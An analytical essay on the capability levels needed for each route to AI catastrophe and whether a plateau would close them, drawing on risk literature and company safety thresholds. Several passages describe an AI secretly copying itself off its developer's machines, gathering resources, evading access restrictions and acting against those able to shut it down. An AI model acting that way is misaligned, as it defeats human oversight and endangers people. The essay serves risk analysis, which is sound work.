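# How Capable AI Would Have to Be for Each Route to Catastrophe, and Which Routes a Plateau Would Close

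## The routes to catastrophe and the plateau objection

Most warnings of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) concern systems far more capable than those in use today. According to the plateau objection, the catastrophe will not happen if AI stops improving before it reaches that level. Nobody would then have built a superintelligence (an AI that outdoes humans at practically everything), so there would be no need to settle what one would do with its power. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) lists a "technical plateau" among four ways humanity might survive AI.

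The plateau objection gains support whenever progress looks slow. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, a language model that disappointed many people who had expected a leap. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, the writer Cal Newport asked whether AI was already about as good as it would be for a while. He asked because companies had been getting smaller and smaller gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model is trained on huge amounts of text, and had turned to refining finished models for particular tasks. Newport was concerned with hype and jobs, but a reader commenting under the essay applied the idea to safety, arguing that a plateau would be the ideal outcome because people would keep a useful tool and escape the major existential risks.

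AI has improved a great deal since then, so the essay was wrong as a forecast for 2026, but its underlying idea has survived. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, Stanford's hundred-year study of AI now describes scaling, or building ever larger models, as running into limits.

The plateau objection, that dangerous AI will never arrive, tends to get mixed up with the complaint that it is late. David Sacks, the Trump administration's lead adviser on AI, declared after GPT-5 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", and a White House colleague said much the same about imminent human-level AI. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, contains the obvious answer that the case for concern never depended on a date. It "isn't about imminence", as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell put it. That is a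 fair reply to Sacks, but it doesn't answer the plateau objection.

### What a plateau is

A plateau is a lasting halt in the growth of what the best AI systems can do. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, describes one in a scenario called "Progress Stalls". In that scenario, the most advanced systems stay roughly as they are until 2030, while existing AI keeps spreading and people build new applications on it. The paper treats this scenario as plausible, along with three others that range up to a dramatic acceleration, and assigns no probabilities.

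A plateau is different from slow adoption and from a ban. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* treats adoption, meaning how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they grant it, as a separate uncertainty. Under a ban, such as the international agreement to halt dangerous advances that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose, people hold back from building systems they could build.

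The plateau objection is worth little until someone specifies the level of capability at which AI would stall. AI could stall once it can give a layperson an expert's advice, or only after it has overtaken the best human organisations, and those outcomes would be very different. Hobbs and colleagues worked from information up to October 2025, and the best systems of December 2026 are already above the level at which they imagined progress stalling. The length of the plateau also matters. If progress stalled until 2030 and then resumed, every danger that the stall had held off would become a concern again.

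### Five routes

The main reply to the objection is that catastrophe could come by several routes, which need not all require equally capable AI. Kaj Sotala made the general point in 2018, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*. He wrote that most discussion had followed one plot, in which a research group builds a general AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics could correctly object that such a specific plot depends on many details, each of which makes it less likely. Sotala therefore looked for paths of the form "A or B or C could happen".

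A route is a path from AI to catastrophe. Its minimum capability level is the lowest level of AI capability at which the route could plausibly be completed, given stated access, resources and defences. A plateau closes a route if it keeps AI below that level. A plateau that only makes the route slower or less likely does not close it.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to do mass harm, above all with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The AI supplies knowledge or labour that the attackers lack. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released a toxic liquid in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. A similar cult could, for example, learn from an AI how to make and spread a pandemic pathogen.

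War between states is a route to catastrophe if AI makes a major war more likely or more destructive. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, lists a scenario in which automated systems miscalculate or weaken nuclear deterrence, leading to unintended escalation. For example, a warning system could report missiles that do not exist, leaving a government minutes to decide whether to fire back.

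In a seizure of power, a small group uses AI to take and keep control of a state or the world. The AI does what the group tells it. For example, a president might use automated surveillance to find opponents before they can organise, and then cancel elections for good.

In a gradual loss of human influence, companies, governments and private people hand one function after another to AI because it works well and is profitable, until humans can no longer steer the whole system. This involves no coup and perhaps no malicious actor. In Sotala's small-scale example, a company's AI only gives advice, but the advice has never been wrong, and nobody will risk their job by going against it.

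Takeover is the route usually shown in films. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses the word only for cases in which AI systems themselves actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. He distinguishes takeover from the other two kinds of disempowerment just described. One example would be an AI that secretly copies itself out of its developer's computers, gathers money and helpers, and then moves against the people who could switch it off.

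Hendrycks and colleagues divide the risks differently, into four categories: malicious use, competitive races, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AIs. They put the permanent concentration of power under malicious use, alongside bioterrorism. This grouping makes it harder to judge the effect of a plateau, because the AI that would help a terrorist and the AI that would keep a dictator in office could have very different capabilities. Their organisational accidents mostly contribute to other routes. If a laboratory lets a dangerous model leak, somebody still has to misuse it, or the model itself has to do the damage.

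The routes can also combine. A war could give a small group a chance to seize power, and an AI attempting a takeover could use a terrorist's pathogen. Sotala adds that a disaster short of extinction could weaken institutions enough that they handle the next out-of-control AI project worse.

### Conjunctive and disjunctive arguments

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two ways to model a disaster. In a conjunctive model, the disaster happens only if all of several conditions hold, so it can be no more probable than the least probable condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of the conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable condition. The entry's conjunctive example is Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 model of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI as the joint occurrence of six conditions.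 Its disjunctive example is Nate Soares's 2022 argument that any of several conditions would bring ruin.

Some invented numbers show how much it matters whether an argument is a chain of steps or a set of independent routes. If an argument has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If there are instead five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of ending in disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Refuting one step defeats the first argument, while ruling out one route in the second only lowers the chance of disaster from 41% to 34%.

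This is why Sotala thought the disjunctive form so important. In the chapter his post summarises, published in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (Sotala, 2024), he starts by noting that critics tend to find a key premise they can reject and then discard the entire case for risk. He argues that the right response is to lay out the different ways a catastrophe could happen and see whether the case depends on premises that are easy to refute.

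But counting routes does not by itself answer the plateau objection. The 41% figure was calculated as if the routes were independent, and a plateau would affect several of them at once. Each route also requires several things together. Misuse, for instance, takes a person with the intent, an AI that is good enough, the materials and a failure of defences. Catastrophe therefore requires every step of at least one route. If every route includes the step "AI becomes vastly more capable than it is now", a single plateau closes all of them, however many there are. The objection fails only if at least one route can do without that step.

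Anyone who thinks a plateau would prevent catastrophe has to place it below the minimum capability needed for the easiest route. If the plateau is at or above that minimum, at least one route remains open, though that route may still be very unlikely.

### From superintelligence to crucial capabilities

Sotala's second contribution was to consider skills separately instead of treating capability as a single quantity. He observed that superintelligence worries people because they assume it would have the skills needed to take over the world. An AI with only those skills would be just as worrying, though it might be "dumb" in most respects and nobody would call it superintelligent. He calls such skills crucial capabilities and concentrates on three that an AI could use to do major damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. The question is then how good an AI would have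 to be at one of these skills to be dangerous.

The change of question also answers the common criticism that superintelligence is a confused idea because intelligence has many dimensions. Intelligence may have many dimensions, but an AI would need to excel only in those that matter for causing the damage. According to the chapter, skills confined to one narrow domain could appear at any stage between specialised programs and superintelligence, so they could appear before a plateau or, if there is no plateau, later.

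Sotala did not specify the capability levels. He said that he had no comprehensive list of crucial capabilities, and he stressed that the dangerous level depends on circumstances. For example, how good an AI must be at biological attack to pose a major risk depends on how good the world is at biological defence. Even if AI did not change, better vaccines would raise the minimum level and neglected public health would lower it.

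His plainest example requires no superior skill. Someone with the authority to use a nuclear power's arsenal could start World War III with ordinary human intelligence, "no superhuman smarts needed". The danger comes from access, meaning the actions someone is in a position to carry out. The example leaves open how an AI would get such authority, which states guard more closely than almost anything else, but it does show that the size of a catastrophe need not depend on the cleverness of whoever causes it.

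Sotala also set a lower threshold for how much power counts as dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a superiority, technological or otherwise, great enough to allow "complete world domination". Sotala added the term *major strategic advantage* for a superiority "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". An AI could cause a catastrophe without ever dominating the world, for example if it wrecked civilisation and was destroyed in the process.

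There is a decent argument for studying only the decisive kind, because people who could cope with an AI capable of dominating the world could probably cope with a weaker one too. Sotala accepts this but sees two problems with such a narrow focus. If world domination by AI turns out to be extremely unlikely, the whole subject will wrongly look irrelevant. Some defences might also keep an AI from dominating the world without keeping it from killing a great many people. He adds that an AI with rivals might have reason to attack well before it was sure of winning.

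### Three endpoints

Whether a plateau closes a route depends on which of three outcomes the route is supposed to lead to. The first is a catastrophe in Sotala's sense, serious harm on a global scale with ten million deaths or more. Aum Shinrikyo's attack fell short of that death toll by a factor of more than 700,000. The second is permanent loss of human control, in which people in general lose their say over how civilisation develops, either to AI systems or to a handful of humans who command them. The third is human extinction.

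Writers define the second endpoint differently. Bales's term "disenfranchisement" covers only cases in which humans as a species lose their influence, so even an absolute human dictatorship would not qualify. But Bales (2025) also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts both a permanent, dystopian dictatorship and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as existential catastrophes. Cappelen and colleagues would not count AI systems holding political power as existential if people kept a good deal of freedom in their private lives; humans would have to lose the ability to make meaningful choices. Ord's wider definition is better suited to asking how capable AI would have to be at minimum, since a seizure of power would otherwise be excluded from the second endpoint by definition.

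The minimum depends heavily on whether we choose the first endpoint or the third. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes how he and two colleagues investigated whether AI could kill everyone. They concluded that nuclear war would most likely fail to do it, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in existence. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave over 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Either event would far exceed the ten-million mark.

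Vermeer's team found that an AI would need to do four things to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade humans to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep running after the society that maintained it had collapsed. A terrorist group or a pair of warring governments could kill ten million people with AI that could do none of the four. If AI progress plateaued, AI might well never be able to survive without human upkeep. Extinction, the third endpoint, would then be out of reach for an AI acting on its own, but the first endpoint would still be possible.

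Gradual loss of influence could lead to the second endpoint without any deaths, so that endpoint does not fall neatly between the other two. Anyone who counts only deaths will conclude that this route cannot end in catastrophe, however capable AI becomes.

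## What a minimum capability level is

Let P(*c*) be the chance, over a stated period, that a given route ends in catastrophe if the best available AI has capability *c*. Everything else stays as it is, including who can use the AI, what they own, and how well society defends itself. The route's minimum capability level is the lowest *c* at which P(*c*) is high enough to call the catastrophe plausible.

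Facts about AI don't determine how likely a catastrophe must be to count as plausible. Someone who counts a one-in-a-thousand chance will set the minimum lower than someone who requires one in ten, even if they agree about everything the technology can do. Some disputes about whether a plateau would keep the world safe are really disputes about this cutoff.

### Necessary and sufficient levels

The minimum capability level for a route to catastrophe is the level AI must reach for that route to be open. A sufficient level would be one at which catastrophe follows more or less whatever people do. It can be far above the minimum, and some routes may have no sufficient level. For example, no AI adviser, however good, can make a terrorist attack happen if nobody wants to carry one out.

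Showing that AI has stalled below the sufficient level therefore doesn't close a route. Whether a route is open is also a separate question from how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, thought AI companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid too little attention to how likely that was. Whether it could is the right question for deciding if a plateau closes a route, but how much to worry about a route that stays open also depends on how likely the harm is.

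The requirements differ from route to route. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe misuse in terms of an AI's capability, its access, the harmful purposes of its users and the weakness of safeguards. For an AI acting against people on its own, they add autonomy, persistence and strategic competence. They therefore reject the claim that every route requires superintelligence, but they note that this doesn't show that a moderately capable AI could cause extinction or a permanent loss of control. Showing that would still require describing a credible path to either outcome.

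An AI can also be dangerous because it fails. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates hazards in which an AI succeeds at something people do not want from hazards in which it fails at something they do want. A warning system that reports missiles where there are none belongs to the second kind. To cause harm this way, the AI only has to be good enough for people to rely on it, since nobody would act on a false alarm from a system that was wrong every day.

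### Sharp thresholds and smooth slopes

In most cases P(*c*) probably climbs gradually, although the word "level" suggests a line with safety on one side and danger on the other. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models cyberattacks this way. It first estimates the risk without AI, then adjusts the estimates for individual steps of an attack according to how well an AI does on a relevant test, such as a coding benchmark for the step of writing malware. A better score raises the estimated risk somewhat, and there is no threshold score at which the danger begins.

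When a job has many steps, gradual improvement at each step can look like a sudden jump in the ability to finish the whole job. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give the arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If an AI gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the job, its chance of finishing *t* steps is *p*ᵗ. Its chance of finishing a hundred steps is about 0.6% if it gets each step right 95% of the time, 37% at 99% and 90% at 99.9%. The number of steps it can finish with a 50% chance of success is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), or about 14 at 95%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

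The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the AI never corrects itself, but Sinha and colleagues found that real models depart from both assumptions. They had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and nearly all of them got the first step right. In the first experiment, where models had to answer without reasoning in writing, even the best one's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. Models also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, but those that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps.

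It is hard to tell from short tests where AI has stalled. An AI that stalled at getting 99% of steps right and one that stalled at 99.9% would score nearly the same on a short test, but the second could manage jobs ten times as long.

Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about whole routes. Simultaneous changes in several factors, such as skill, access and the weakness of safeguards, can produce a steep rise in harm without any break in the curve. Their S-shaped curve is an illustration and is not fitted to data. Calling a steep enough rise a threshold is not very misleading, as long as one remembers that the threshold moves whenever any of the other factors changes.

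### Skill, numbers, speed and cost

An AI can become more dangerous without becoming any cleverer. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm done by a success. More skill raises P, and perhaps h. But AI can also raise N, by putting attempts within reach of more people or by letting one person run many at once. Doubling the attempts does as much expected harm as doubling the success rate.

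They also multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public service and less than 1 for restricted access. It may be more than 1 for a model that anyone can download, because users can copy the model, alter it and remove its safeguards.

An AI can make up for low skill by making many attempts, but only if each attempt has some chance of success. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. The harm per success matters too, since no amount of credit card fraud would do as much harm as a pandemic.

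An AI's speed matters when defenders have limited time to respond, and its cost determines who can afford to attempt an attack. AI can keep getting faster and cheaper after the best systems stop gaining skill, so it can become more dangerous even during a plateau.

### One model in different hands

A model might answer questions about biology as well as a good expert does. To kill on a huge scale, an attacker using it would still have to obtain a workable design, produce the pathogen, and have it spread faster than public health services can respond. All three steps must succeed, so the attacker's overall chance of success is the product of the chances of each step.

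In this invented example, the model's help raises a novice's chance of getting a workable design from 1% to 50%, and a state laboratory's from 90% to 95%. The model doesn't help with production, where the novice succeeds 2% of the time and the laboratory 80%. The pathogen spreads faster than the response can contain it 30% of the time, or 3% in a society with better defences.

| Chance that the attack succeeds | Without AI | With the model | With the model, against better defences |
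|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.006% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| State laboratory | 21.6% | 22.8% | 2.3% |

Suppose that a 0.1% chance of success counts as plausible. The novice reaches that threshold with the model's help but falls below it again when defences improve, even though the model hasn't changed. The laboratory was above the threshold before it had any AI, so it makes little sense to ask how capable AI must be for the laboratory to complete the route.

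The relevant measure is therefore uplift, meaning how much more people can do with AI than with the other means open to them. Who gets more uplift can depend on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. The model multiplies the novice's chance by 50 and the laboratory's by less than 1.06, yet it adds only 0.3 percentage points to the novice's chance and 1.2 to the laboratory's.

The table's figures also depend on what equipment the model can use. If the novice's model could operate an automated laboratory, the 2% chance of successful production might rise a good deal, even if the model's knowledge stayed the same.

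The table also leaves out how many people would try. Koessler and colleagues call capability an "imperfect proxy for risk" because risk also depends on the number of malicious actors, their resources and willingness, and how well society has prepared. A government, for example, has strong reasons not to release something that would kill its own citizens. A thousand determined novices with a 0.3% chance each would together have a 95% chance of at least one success.

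A minimum capability level therefore means little unless it specifies who is using the AI. Companies sometimes specify this in their own rules. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic threshold about significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds".

### Intelligence, knowledge and control

The novice and the laboratory differ in what they know and what they can do, and an AI system's own powers divide up in much the same way. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, splits them into three. Intelligence (I) is how well a system picks hypotheses that turn out to be right, compared with another system that has the same knowledge and the same computing budget. Knowledge (K) is the relevant information it can reach without running experiments or breaking in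 anywhere. Control (C) is the set of actions it can actually carry out, given its tools, permissions and physical access. Each runs from 0 to 1, and competence, or real-world impact, is

IKC + KC + C.

C is what control can do alone. A ruler of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state can do enormous damage without understanding much. KC is the use of known procedures, which takes knowledge and control but no great intelligence. IKC is discovery, which takes intelligence, knowledge and control. Luuk gives the example of Archimedes, who was brilliant but could not have discovered relativity because he lacked the mathematics and measurements that others accumulated over the next two thousand years.

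Luuk offers the sum as an accounting device and does not claim to have measured anything with it. That caution is needed because the formula assumes that control matters most, so it can't be evidence that it does. The formula can be rewritten as C × (1 + K + IK), and the bracket is always between 1 and 3, so knowledge and intelligence together can at most triple what control achieves alone. The formula also takes C as given, although a clever AI might gain control by hacking or persuading people. Luuk answers that well-designed institutions require several independent approvals, so deceiving one employee is not enough, but other institutions may be easier to fool.

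He uses the split to ask how a superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe quickly, meaning within minutes to a couple of weeks. He describes three fast routes:

- **A disaster waiting to happen.** Something that can cause a catastrophe already exists, and the AI only has to get past whatever guards it.
- **Digital escalation.** Everything the AI must learn and do happens inside computers, where it can test an idea almost at once.
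- **Physical innovation.** The AI has to invent something new in the physical world, such as a novel pathogen, and must wait for experiments.

Luuk argues that physical innovation fails as a fast route to catastrophe, because decisive experiments take months or years no matter who runs them. It might still succeed slowly. His argument doesn't rule out the other two routes, which are a bigger problem for the plateau objection. If the dangerous machinery already exists and is poorly secured, an AI well short of superintelligence may be able to gain access to it.

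### How much time intelligence saves

Luuk also tries to put a limit on what intelligence can do. In his model an AI repeatedly picks a hypothesis to test. With probability *b*, which stands for its intelligence, it picks the best one available. Otherwise it picks at random, and a share *r* of the hypotheses are productive. Its chance of picking a productive one is therefore

*b* + (1 − *b*)*r*.

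Suppose a very intelligent AI has *b* = 0.9, an ordinary one has *b* = 0.1, and one hypothesis in ten is productive (*r* = 0.1). The intelligent AI picks a productive hypothesis with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and the ordinary one with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The speedup is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8. As productive hypotheses become rarer and *r* nears 0, the speedup approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9, but it never exceeds 9, however hard the problem is.

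Luuk's simulations stayed within the limit. He had agents search through 100 hypotheses that might succeed, and in the harder scenarios he added 900 that never would. Some hypotheses became testable only after the agent had confirmed others. In a digital setting without safeguards, the agent at 0.9 finished in 10.5 units of time on average and the agent at 0.1 in 90.3, a speedup of 8.6. In a physical setting, where each test took a hundred times as long, the agent at 0.9 needed 979 units, and an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis still needed 902.

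Part of this limit arises because *b* is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so nothing can be more than ten times as fast as an agent at 0.1. The tenfold figure also depends on Luuk's choice of 0.1 for the ordinary agent. Compared with an agent at 0.009, which he also simulated, an AI at 0.9 could be up to 100 times as fast. The model gives no basis for placing human scientists on this scale.

Choosing a scale that stops at 1 also matters. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that many bounded measures of AI are closely related to measures with no upper limit. For example, an AI's success rate on a fixed task can't go above 100%, but the length of the tasks it can complete with tolerable reliability can keep growing.

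In Luuk's model, a wrong pick only wastes time. If productive hypotheses are very rare, raising *b* from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the AI only about 4% faster. But if a wrong pick ended the attempt, as it might for an intruder whom an alarm would expose, the same improvement would raise the chance of completing a hundred steps from 0.6% to 37%.

Luuk also holds the time each test takes fixed, however intelligent the AI is. He calls this the model's "strongest structural commitment". A better scientist might design one experiment that tests many hypotheses, find a cheap substitute for an expensive trial, or build an instrument that makes later tests quick. Luuk replies that the new method would itself need testing. That is true, but it would need testing only once, and every later test could be faster. He acknowledges that the simulation leaves this possibility out.

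Intelligence saves time that would have been spent on bad ideas, but it doesn't by itself eliminate the tests a project needs or provide any permission it requires. Running many experiments at once gets more of them done, but it doesn't shorten one that has to run for six months.

When Luuk added ten checkpoints with compulsory delays to the digital setting, the speedup of the agent with intelligence 0.9 over the agent with intelligence 0.1 fell from 8.6 to 2.8. He concludes that checkpoints slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. This is true relative to each agent's original time, since the 0.9 agent took 4.9 times as long as before and the 0.1 agent only 1.6 times as long. But the 0.1 agent lost more time in absolute terms (about 56 units against 41). The 0.9 agent also still finished far ahead, so the delays would protect people only if they used the time to notice and respond.

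The intelligence a route requires depends partly on how much physical testing and how many access barriers it involves. A plateau in intelligence protects least against routes with little testing and few barriers.

### No agreed threshold for loss of control

Researchers have not even agreed on which skills to measure for loss of control to AI systems. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025; also known as *The Loss of Control Playbook*), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works on the dangers of advanced AI. It found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage.

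They found no clear consensus on which capabilities an AI would need, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, or at what level any of them becomes dangerous. The International AI Safety Report and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both list deception, self-replication and the ability to do AI research. The Safety Report also lists others, including persuasion and theory of mind (working out what others think). Researchers also disagree about whether an AI that survives and adapts on its own would have to be able to copy itself to be a threat. Definitions of loss of control vary in how intelligent the AI has to be. Some writers mean superintelligence, while Stuart Russell refers only to a "sufficiently capable machine".

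Another weakness of thresholds for single skills is that skills combine. An AI that was fairly good at both hacking and persuasion might do something that neither skill would make possible alone, and Stix and colleagues found no agreed way to account for this.

Because there is no consensus on the minimum capability level for takeover, nobody can say with confidence that a plateau at any particular level would close that route. The minimum might still be very high.

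Stix and colleagues respond by focusing on access rather than skill, since people can limit access without knowing the threshold. They look at where an organisation uses an AI, what the AI has the technical means to do, and what it has permission to do. For example, an AI might be able to open and read a social media site but have no permission to post. They acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced AI might persuade people to give it more access, or get around the restrictions.

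### A five-level ladder

Comparing the routes still requires a common scale. The ladder below is only a rough guide to the capability level at which each route becomes possible, and it is not an established scale.

| Level | What the AI can do | For example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expert adviser | Gives a non-specialist the advice a human expert would give | Tells a shopkeeper what a tax lawyer would |
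| 2. Autonomous specialist | Alone completes professional digital work of a day or more in some fields | Finds and repairs a fault in a large program |
| 3. General remote worker | Does nearly any job done through a computer, including long projects, as well as a competent professional | Runs a company's accounts for a year |
| 4. Full human substitute | With robots, also does the physical work of an economy or an army | Builds and maintains power stations |
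| 5. Broadly superhuman | Outdoes the best human organisations at strategy, science and persuasion | Plans a campaign better than any government could |

The best models of December 2026 stand roughly at Level 2.

The ladder misleads partly because real systems are uneven. The same AI may outdo every human expert in one field and fail at office work that a trainee could do. For each route, the relevant measure is how good the AI is at the skills that route uses, which is what Sotala meant by crucial capabilities. A plateau might be uneven too, with robotics stalled and software still improving. The ladder also ranks only skill. It leaves out how many copies are running, what they cost and what they have access to, so "this route opens at Level 2" is short for "at Level 2, given this access, these resources and these defences".

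Levels 4 and 5 could arrive in either order, despite their numbering. Robots might run mines, factories and armies while the AI directing them is no wiser than a competent manager. Or an AI might out-think every government before any robot could reliably repair a power line. A plateau at Level 4 therefore means Level 4 without Level 5. Level 5 without Level 4 is a separate case, in which the AI would still need people to keep its electricity on.

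## Thresholds that developers and policy researchers have written down

AI companies must decide every few months whether a new model is safe to release, so they have had to choose capability thresholds before researchers agree on them. The largest companies have published frameworks of if-then commitments. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and it will delay the model if they aren't ready. The "if" conditions are the most concrete attempt so far to specify how much capability each danger requires.

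### Karnofsky's six tripwires

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tried to work out where the thresholds should be, because the companies had published theirs with little explanation of how they chose them. (He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) He calls a capability that should trigger costly safeguards a tripwire, and he proposes six. An AI would cross one of them if it could:

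- advise someone with a college education but no relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- raise several states' modest weapons programmes to the level of a well-funded team of top experts as of 2023
- bring a moderately resourced state's hackers level with the best intelligence services
- dramatically speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable, previously unknown software flaws
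- dramatically increase how many people a professional persuader can win over per dollar
- do all the work of a top AI company's main research teams at similar cost, or otherwise make AI progress dramatically faster than it was in 2022–2024

Karnofsky included a capability only if, were demanding safeguards not in place, it would bring a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. He also left out dangers that people could prevent quickly and cheaply, and those that defenders would probably contain in time. If AI made fraud easy, for example, banks would respond to the early cases by improving their fraud detection before the losses became enormous.

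The damage test is much easier to meet than the ten-million-death threshold for a catastrophe. Even at $1 million per death, ten million deaths would amount to $10 trillion, a hundred times Karnofsky's larger figure. He cites an estimate of $10 billion for the damage from NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack far less serious than a pandemic. The biological tripwires easily meet the test, since COVID-19 cost trillions, but he admits that the case for the cyber tripwires is probably weaker.

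For most of the list, Karnofsky asked what would happen if an AI matched some kind of human expert and people could run many copies of it and give many users access. Much of the danger comes from the copying. Few people know how to make a biological weapon, and even fewer of them want to, but an AI adviser would be available to anyone with access to the model. The top AI research teams probably have at most a few hundred people each, and an AI that could do their work might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more.

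Two of the tripwires don't follow this pattern. To cross the one for finding software flaws, an AI would have to be far better than human experts at that one skill. The persuasion tripwire measures results per dollar, so an AI might cross it by being cheap, even if it were no more persuasive than a decent canvasser.

None of the six requires Level 4 or Level 5 on the ladder, partly because Karnofsky was looking for capabilities that might arrive soon and pictured AI working through a computer as a remote employee would. His list therefore gives no reason to think that the dangers he left out need less capability than he assumed, or that they matter less.

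### Limit evaluations

Karnofsky thought the companies' tests were much easier than the dangerous tasks. An AI that can answer questions about biological weapons may still be far from being able to coach an amateur through making one. He therefore paired his tripwires with limit evaluations, the hardest tests that someone could in principle run within about a year and use to make a decision.

To test whether AI could help an amateur make a weapon, researchers would recruit capable people with no relevant training, give them basic equipment and the AI, and have them attempt harmless laboratory tasks as difficult as the hardest parts of making a weapon. A control group would attempt the same tasks without the AI. A precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory challenged physicists fresh from their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.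 To test persuasion, experts would look for the cheapest way to change a vote using AI and compare its cost with that of television advertising or canvassing.

Failing a limit evaluation is good evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability. A pass is weaker evidence that it has the capability, because a model that succeeds in a controlled setting might not make much difference in the real world. But no harder test would be left to resolve the doubt, so Karnofsky argues that the developer should then act as if the model could well have the capability.

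### What the companies have set

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set a threshold at helping a non-expert make a known biological weapon. Google DeepMind's 2024 wording, which Karnofsky quotes, is "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective July) gives someone with an undergraduate science degree as an example of a non-expert, and covers chemical weapons as well as biological ones. OpenAI has two levels for each danger, High and Critical. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines High for biology and chemistry as meaningfully helping novices create known severe threats.

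Anthropic and OpenAI each have a higher threshold for new kinds of weapon. An AI crosses Anthropic's if it lets a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and if the weapon could do as much harm as COVID-19. An AI reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle with no human involved.

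OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity requires the AI to work alone. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when told only the broad goal. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one. For example, if the resources and efficiency behind AI normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year.

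OpenAI's High level for AI research is much lower. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches it by having the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI's Critical level is full automation of the research.

The table places each threshold roughly on the five-level ladder.

| Threshold | Level | What the company has announced |
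|---|---|---|
| Novice makes a known weapon (OpenAI, High) | 1 | Treats GPT-6 Astra as having reached it, September 2026 |
| Novice makes a known weapon (Anthropic) | 1 | Has the matching safeguards in place |
| New kinds of weapon (OpenAI, Critical) | 2 or above | GPT-6 Astra has not reached it, September 2026 |
| New kinds of weapon (Anthropic) | 1 to 2 | Plans to extend existing safeguards to more uses |
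| Autonomous cyberattack (OpenAI, Critical) | 2 | GPT-6 Astra has reached it, September 2026 |
| An assistant for every AI researcher (OpenAI, High) | 2 | GPT-6.2 Astra has reached it, November 2026 |
| Replacing all AI researchers, or doubling progress (Anthropic) | 3, in one field | Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier, lower threshold, February 2026 |

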